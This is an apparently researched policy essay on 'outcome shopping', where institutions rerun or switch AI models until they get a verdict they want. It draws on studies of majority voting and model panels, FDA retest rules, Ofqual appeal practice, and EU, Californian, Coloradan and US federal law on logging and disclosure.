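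But voting makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right. If the leak was slow, "deny" is the correct answer on this file, and taking the majority of five runs cuts the chance of getting it from 30% to 16%.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Using the majority answer from the 64 runs instead of a single answer made one model less likely to be right on 56.6% of the questions, and the other on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 70 percentage points. Both models got most of the questions wrong to begin with, so voting should hurt a stronger model in fewer cases.

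*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that voting helped on easy questions and made no difference or did harm on hard ones. Voting would therefore help the insurer most on clear claims. If the model denies a clearly covered claim in 1% of runs, a majority vote over five runs would deny it about once in 100,000 votes.

Agreement between runs may also be weaker evidence of a correct answer when the model reasons before it answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on, so five identical denials might all repeat the same mistake.

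Voting also needs a limit of one vote per claim. An employee who could repeat the whole vote would get a majority for "deny" after about six votes on average (31 runs), at a cost of roughly $6.

### Panels of different models

An insurer might hope to avoid repeated mistakes by polling models from several vendors, but these share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The number of independent voters that such a panel is worth is roughly

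k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer, so a letter reporting that nine AI systems had all recommended denial would sound more conclusive than it was.

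In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had panels of models choose the better of two answers. The three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a panel of 15 models on legal questions.

| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
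|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, first set of sentences | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli: same models, second set | — | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models | 66% | — | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models | 92% | 93% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: same three, safety questions | 71% | — | 68.0% |
| Colombian law: 15 models | — | 90.5% | 84.3% |

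A panel of models usually does better than its average member but seldom much better than its best one. *SLMJury* (2026) compared ten three-model juries, and the best jury beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. When models debated, their verdicts were worse than those the strongest debater gave alone.

Still, an insurer can't tell which model is best until it has tested them on claims with known answers, and a panel protects it from relying on a poor one. If it has done the testing, it should probably use the most accurate model and add runs for consistency. On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but no one could tell which without already knowing the answer.

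A more elaborate panel did help in one study. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo trained software to predict which of ten models would judge a given text reliably. The software picked a jury of models for each text and gave more weight to those it rated most reliable. The results matched human experts' rankings better than single models or fixed juries did, and juries of about five to eight worked best. The texts were summaries and answers to questions, so the method might not do as well on decisions about loans or claims. Although the jury changes from text to text, this isn't outcome shopping, because the software picks the models based on the text, not on their verdicts.

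An insurer could also consult a second model only when the first is unsure. This is fair as long as low confidence triggers a second run whether the first verdict was "pay" or "deny". It may not improve accuracy much, though. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model, they beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

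### Correcting a mistake

Some reruns correct a problem with the first run. In an insurance claim, for example, the plumber's report may have been missing a page, a weather lookup may have failed, or the insurer may have learned that this version of the model misreads one firm's forms. The reversal test distinguishes these corrections from outcome shopping. A rerun passes if the insurer would have accepted the same reason for it had the first result gone the other way.

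A missing page passes the test because the insurer would want the page in the file whether the model had approved or denied the claim. A failed lookup passes for the same reason. A known fault in the model version passes only if the insurer reruns every affected file. An objection that the reasoning was unconvincing will usually fail, because an employee who wants a denial rarely checks a denial for weak reasoning.

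The insurer's search for reasons to rerun a file must not depend on the verdict either, so it can't look for errors only after a "pay" verdict. It should check files before the first run, or check a random sample afterward that includes both verdicts. A reviewer can look for files with the same error but the opposite verdict and see whether the insurer reran those too.

Drug manufacturers have faced this problem for decades. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some firms repeated a test until a batch passed and then ignored the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), recommends setting the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand. Under this guidance, a retest replaces the first result only if the laboratory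 identifies a clear error, and the laboratory keeps the original data. If it finds no error, it has to report and consider every result.

The FDA tells analysts who spill a sample to record the spill immediately and not to finish the test just to see the result. Likewise, an employee who notices a missing page while the model is running should cancel the run before reading the output.

The FDA treats planned repeats differently from repeats that follow a bad result. A laboratory may take two or three measurements and report their average as one result if its written method calls for that. It may not average a failed test with later retests. For example, if a drug must contain at least 90% of its stated dose and the first test gives 89%, retests of 90% and 91% would raise the average to a passing 90%, even though they suggest the first result was about right.

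The burst-pipe file shows why the order matters. A planned majority of three runs gives "deny" 22% of the time. If the employee stops after a first "deny" but adds two runs after a first "pay" and follows the majority, the result is "deny" 36% of the time. When a file has one "pay" and two "deny" answers, its log looks the same under both rules.

The FDA's approach treats results unequally, since a failed test always leads to an investigation and a pass usually doesn't. But its strictest rules protect the result that the firm has a motive to discard, and for an insurer, that result is usually a decision to pay the claim.

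Rerunning a file after a genuine correction still gives the employee another random draw. Fixing a misspelled street name can't affect whether the policy covers the leak, but the rerun can still turn "pay" into "deny". The insurer should therefore rerun a file only for an error that could matter to the decision, and it should commit to accepting the new result before seeing it.

### Whether the subject should get a rerun

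The insurer can rerun a policyholder's file in private for 20 cents, but a policyholder who appeals can't run the insurer's prompt at all. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that people subject to a decision need information they can use to demand that an institution revoke, review or rerun it. They suggest letting those people query the model a limited number of times with changed facts. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right, so that people can collect evidence for an appeal.

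Giving subjects a rerun would correct some mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 claims, running the model once per claim produces about 16 denials. If everyone who was denied got one rerun, and the insurer paid whenever the new result was "pay", denials would fall to about 11. The insurer would then pay nearly all the clearly covered claims it had wrongly denied, about four more unclear claims, and one clearly excluded claim for every 200 claims submitted.

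England's exam regulator, Ofqual, rejects this kind of second chance. Two examiners can reasonably give the same essay different marks. Ofqual's *Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* (2016) tells reviewers to correct errors but not to replace one reasonable mark with another, because that would give students who asked for a review an unfair advantage over those who didn't. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, schools sought reviews for only 2.7% of the papers and other components in the summer 2025 GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16.

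AI is making it easier to complain. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that the UK's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. The ombudsman's explanations include AI-drafted submissions, housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights. *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a report that about half the emails to one MP's office now involve AI.

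This weakens Ofqual's objection, because appeals are no longer mainly for people who write confident letters. But if everyone's assistant requested a rerun automatically, the insurer would in effect pay whenever either of two runs gave "pay". An insurer that wants that rule can adopt it openly for everyone. Policyholders could also test versions of an appeal letter on a chatbot at home and submit the first one that worked.

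A better right would let the policyholder use reruns as evidence, without letting a favourable one settle the claim. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. On appeal, the insurer could run the model 20 more times, send the policyholder all the results, and pass the file to a person if at least three were "pay". The burst-pipe file would almost certainly qualify for this review, while about 8% of clearly excluded claims would. The insurer doesn't need the same right, because it could have run the model more times before it wrote the letter.

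An insurer shouldn't reject an appeal just because the model denied the claim in all twenty runs, since the model may be repeating a mistake. If the policyholder points to a specific error, such as a misread date, a person should review it whatever the reruns show.

### Which version to use, and which result stands

The original version is the right one for examining the old decision, but it will repeat any fault that caused the denial.

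A newer version may be more accurate overall, but it can also get cases wrong that the old version got right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studied letting a second model overrule a first model's majority answer on competition mathematics. Overruling could improve a weak model's results, but it showed no advantage over using the more accurate model alone. If the new version is better, the insurer should use it for every open claim, not only for people who appeal. A more expensive model from the same vendor may not help much either, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that such models repeated many of the cheaper models' errors.

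A person therefore has to decide the appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that companies set up an appeal unit separate from the original decision-makers, with an outside ombudsman or tribunal above it. It also recommends guaranteeing reviewers access to the information they need, including material about the model.

How the person reviews the file matters too. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) compared several methods. In one, examiners saw the first mark and changed it only if they couldn't justify it. In another, the first mark stood unless the second differed by more than a set amount, such as three marks. In a third, examiners marked the paper afresh without seeing the first mark.

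The first method seems to work for exams. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reports that reviewers could tell errors from legitimate disagreements, and that more than half of the reviewed marks stayed the same. The method would work badly for language models on close cases. The same model can give contradictory answers that are both well argued, so a reviewer looking only for unreasonable decisions would uphold almost any "deny".

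The insurer's reviewer should therefore decide from the original documents before seeing the model's result, which also reduces automation bias. The reviewer should give reasons for the decision, which should then stand, and the insurer should keep the model's result on file. Another reviewer might have disagreed, but a human reviewer can gather new evidence, for example by phoning the plumber to ask how old the stains were.

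### One unlucky run

The hardest case is a policyholder whose insurer ran the burst-pipe file once, as its published procedure required, and got the 30% answer. There is no error to correct, and nobody shopped for the outcome.

An exam grade can also depend on which examiner marks the paper. FE News, an education news site, describes a student who gets a B although other examiners would legitimately have given an A. A review finds no error, so the B stands. Ofqual replies that students shouldn't get a "second bite of the cherry".

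That reply is reasonable for an employer with ten interview places, because a rerun for one applicant could take a place from another. If the employer told applicants that chance played a part and gave each of them one draw, it can hold them to the result. An insurance claim is different because the policy either covers the leak or doesn't, and paying this policyholder takes nothing directly from another. If reruns show that the answer was close, the policyholder should get a human decision even though the insurer followed its procedure.

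The insurer can prevent most of these cases by using the five-run procedure, which sends 3–2 splits to a person. The chance that the model alone denies the burst-pipe claim would fall from 30% to about 3%, and a policyholder denied this way could still appeal.

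## What the law requires

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. Laws in the United States and the European Union require some institutions to keep AI records or name the AI they used, but none of the main laws expressly requires an institution to report how many times it ran a model on a case. Older rules, such as the ban on misleading customers, may already make much outcome shopping unlawful, but they do little to expose it.

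### A survey of 54 rules

Chou and colleagues looked for rules that would catch someone who picks a model because of the answer it gives. They started from existing lists of regulations, including one of 25 audit policies for public bodies, used a language model to search for more, and then read and sorted the results themselves. The survey covers 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, plus 11 court rulings, in fields such as insurance, hiring, credit, bail and DNA analysis.

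Every field required some documentation of the model. In most fields, a regulator or court could also ask to test the model or see its source code or training data. No field required anyone to register a procedure in advance, although some academic researchers do so voluntarily. Of the safeguards analyzed, only advance registration exposes soft manipulation.

Court cases gave outsiders more access, but mostly in one field. Five of the 11 rulings, all on DNA software, led to source code access. One led to testing, and the other five only to documentation. The surveyed rules for US federal agencies guaranteed no outside access, only the agency's own review.

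Nearly all the rules in the survey come from North America and Europe, and a search by a language model may have missed some. A label such as "documentation" also covers very different duties. Most importantly, Chou and colleagues studied the choice among trained models. A duty to keep records could be more effective against reruns of a language model, because each rerun produces an output that someone can keep.

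The table applies that test to the rules that come closest to covering reruns.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the institution keep discarded outputs? | Must it disclose a change of model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Logging duties start on 2 December 2027 | Unclear | Not to the person affected |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | No, but people can ask for copies of stored ones | No general duty |
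| California employment rules | In force | Probably, for four years | No |
| California police reports | In force | Only the first draft | Program names, but not versions |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Not expressly | Version number on request, after an adverse outcome |
| Proposed US evidence Rule 707 | Not adopted | No, though a judge could ask about deletions | No, though a judge could ask |

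### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July that year postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into products, they apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the technical standards they need, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

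Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the company using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener can count as the provider, and would then have to build in the logging.

Whether these logs would expose a rerun depends on what counts as an event. Article 12 requires logging events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use. Logging every request to a loan system would reveal reruns, but a vendor might argue that logging faults and unusual results is enough.

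Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A lender that reran an application in January could delete the log in July, before the applicant had found a lawyer. Even while the log exists, the applicant has no right to see it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions. If the lender ran the system five times and used one result, it would have to disclose that to give an honest explanation, but the applicant could not check the explanation against the log.

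The burst-pipe claim would probably fall outside these rules, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims on home policies.

### The EU right concerning automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

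This right protects people poorly against outcome shopping. An employee who reads five outputs and picks one is taking part in the decision, so the insurer can argue that it wasn't solely automated. An insurer that ran the model once and followed the answer would find that harder to argue. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this kind of argument somewhat in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

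The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR may help people detect outcome shopping. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a stored model output about a policyholder's claim is probably the policyholder's personal data, even if the insurer didn't follow it. The policyholder could request a copy of the stored outputs and see whether any had recommended paying the claim.

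People can also ask about the logic involved in automated decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court said this logic means the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. If an employee reran the file until the result was "deny", the reruns were part of that procedure.

The GDPR imposes no general duty to keep discarded outputs. It requires organisations to store no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, so an insurer could present deleting the four "pay" answers as good privacy practice.

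### California's employers and police

California's employment regulations come closest to requiring a full record of reruns. Since October 2025 they have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, and they define that data to include data resulting from the use of such a system. Read naturally, the definition covers every score, so an employer that rated an applicant five times and kept only the best score would break the rule. A court might read it more narrowly, as covering only results the employer used.

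These regulations implement the state's law against discrimination. They don't require the employer to tell applicants about reruns or a change of model, but a rejected applicant who sued could ask for the records. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, give people a right to some information about how a tool was used. They apply only when a tool fully or largely replaces human judgement, so they have much the same gap as Article 22.

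California's *Penal Code section 13663* (SB 524) requires a police agency that uses AI to write a report to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail, but this only has to identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio the report is based on. The report must name every AI program used, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

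Suppose an officer dislikes how the first draft describes an arrest, generates five more, and uses the last. The agency has to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer might notice that it called the suspect calm while the official report called the suspect aggressive. But the agency can delete the four drafts in between, and the required record wouldn't show that they existed. Even if the vendor had changed the model between drafts, the report would name the same program.

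The original bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required a record of every change the officer made to the AI's text and of anyone who changed it. The state Assembly later narrowed this audit trail, according to a bill analysis (California Legislature, 2025). Even the original bill might not have covered entire drafts that the officer threw away.

Under the final law, the defence can still compare the AI's first draft with the final report. The digital-rights group EFF supported the law because this draft lets judges, lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote. But the law covers only tools that draft reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it.

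### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but it never took full effect. In April 2026 a federal court halted its enforcement in a case brought by xAI, the developer of Grok, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Inside Colorado’s Senate Bill 26-189*. In May the state replaced the law with one that starts on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law.

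Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an AI output materially influences a decision in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the institution must explain within 30 days what role the AI played. The person can then ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and for a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and can't default to the AI's output.

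A rejected loan applicant could learn which model version produced the rejection, but perhaps not that an earlier version had approved the loan. The law doesn't settle whether that approval influenced the decision. The better reading is that it did, because the lender ran the second version in response to it, though the lender might argue that it ignored the approval.

The law's rules on records leave a similar gap. Institutions have to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to show that they complied, for at least three years. The law lists version identifiers and change logs as examples, but not individual outputs. Developers have to tell their customers about updates likely to affect results, including changes to default settings, but only if they sold, marketed or configured the system for consequential decisions. This notice would help a lender that switched versions without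 noticing, but it doesn't go to applicants.

Insurers already subject to a Colorado law on their use of algorithms count as complying with the new duties, so the policyholder with the burst pipe would probably get none of these rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, but this grace period isn't guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations. A company whose employee keeps rerunning files after approvals might not get it, because the reruns would be hard to explain as an oversight.

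### Evidence in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods, and any AI tools they rely on, are reliable. The law is less clear when a witness with no expertise presents an AI output. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

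Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standard for expert testimony to AI-generated evidence. The drafting committee published it for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft, which would usually require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side.

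The revised draft doesn't mention reruns, but its explanatory note would help expose them. Under the note, judges would usually consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. The note also suggests that the other side could challenge an AI output by showing that it conflicts with earlier ones. Four discarded "pay" answers would be strong evidence of such a conflict, but the policyholder's lawyer would have to know about them.

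Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether courts need the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

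Ontario is considering a rule that deals more directly with prompts. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that judges could ask a party to identify the AI system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts. Judge Peter Lauwers, who chairs the drafting committee, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, as opposed to asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. Parties could refuse to disclose prompts, which can reveal a lawyer's strategy, but the judge could then exclude the evidence.

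This would discourage lawyers from using a loaded prompt more than from running a neutral one repeatedly. A lawyer who ran a neutral prompt ten times could hand over the prompt and the one helpful answer, and the judge would have to ask specifically for the other nine.

### Older duties that may reach reruns

Public agencies have to give real reasons for their decisions. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside federal decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. A benefits office that reran a claim until it got a refusal, then gave the model's reasons as its own, could face the same objection.

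The claimant would first have to get the evidence. Courts normally review the record the agency compiles, and agencies usually leave out their internal deliberations. An agency might treat the discarded outputs as part of those deliberations. To see more than the record, a claimant generally has to show strong signs of bad faith, which is hard to do without those outputs.

Lawsuits between private parties allow a wider search. In discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant information, the policyholder could request every AI output on the burst-pipe claim. An expert witness also has to disclose the facts or data they *considered*, not only those they relied on, so an expert who read ten outputs and cited one should disclose all ten.

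Federal rules usually protect the work of a consulting expert who won't testify from disclosure. A lawyer could therefore have a consultant try ten models, then give the testifying expert only the one that helped. The testifying expert could truthfully say that they ran one model once. The kind of registered plan that Chou and colleagues recommend for expert evidence would prevent this, but only if it also covered the consultant's work.

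Discovery also can't recover outputs that nobody saved. The duty to preserve evidence starts when a party should expect a lawsuit, and the harshest penalties for losing electronic records require proof that the party meant to keep them from the other side. An insurer that deletes all unused outputs every night, long before any dispute, may not be breaking these rules.

The ban on misleading statements fits outcome shopping best, since outcome shopping by definition involves presenting a chosen result as the ordinary one. Federal consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, and leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. Insurance is mostly a state matter, and the model law behind many states' rules requires insurers to give a reasonable and accurate explanation when they deny a claim. A letter that blames old water stains is arguably inaccurate if the employee was looking for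 any ground to deny. But the model law mainly targets flagrant violations and general business practices, so a regulator might need evidence from many claim files.

When a lender refuses a loan, the official interpretation of US credit rules requires it to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. This may not prevent a lender from hiding outcome shopping. If it tried three models and used the only one that rejected the applicant, it could list that model's factors accurately without mentioning the other two.

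### Whether new rules are needed

The US Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that Rule 707 addressed a speculative future problem, according to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026). *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (LexVisio, 2026) reports that the American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness described searching for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and finding none by January 2026. General duties also have the advantage of not depending on a definition of AI. For example, a ban on misleading letters works the same way whether an insurer shops among chatbots or human adjusters.

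Furman reports that many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage the practice. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

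The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that outcome shopping is rare. A party who receives an AI output in court knows it exists and can object. But a policyholder who receives a denial has no reason to suspect that four earlier runs approved the claim, so there would be few lawsuits even if the practice were common.

Existing duties are probably strong enough to punish a proven case of outcome shopping, at least when the institution gave a false explanation, but they provide no way to obtain the proof. A narrow new rule could therefore require institutions to keep every output on a consequential decision for as long as someone can challenge the decision, and to state in the decision letter how many times they ran a model. Existing bans on false statements could then apply to anyone who misreported that number.

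Such a rule would need an exception to the usual pressure to delete personal data, and it would still miss most model runs on personal phones.

Requiring disclosure of repeated runs might not need a new statute everywhere. A Colorado law requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules on its new disclosures by 1 January 2027, and these rules may set standards for describing the role AI played in a decision. They could require lenders and employers to say how many times they ran the system and whether the results agreed. Most insurers would still be exempt, but the same law lets the state's insurance commissioner write new rules on what insurers tell consumers.
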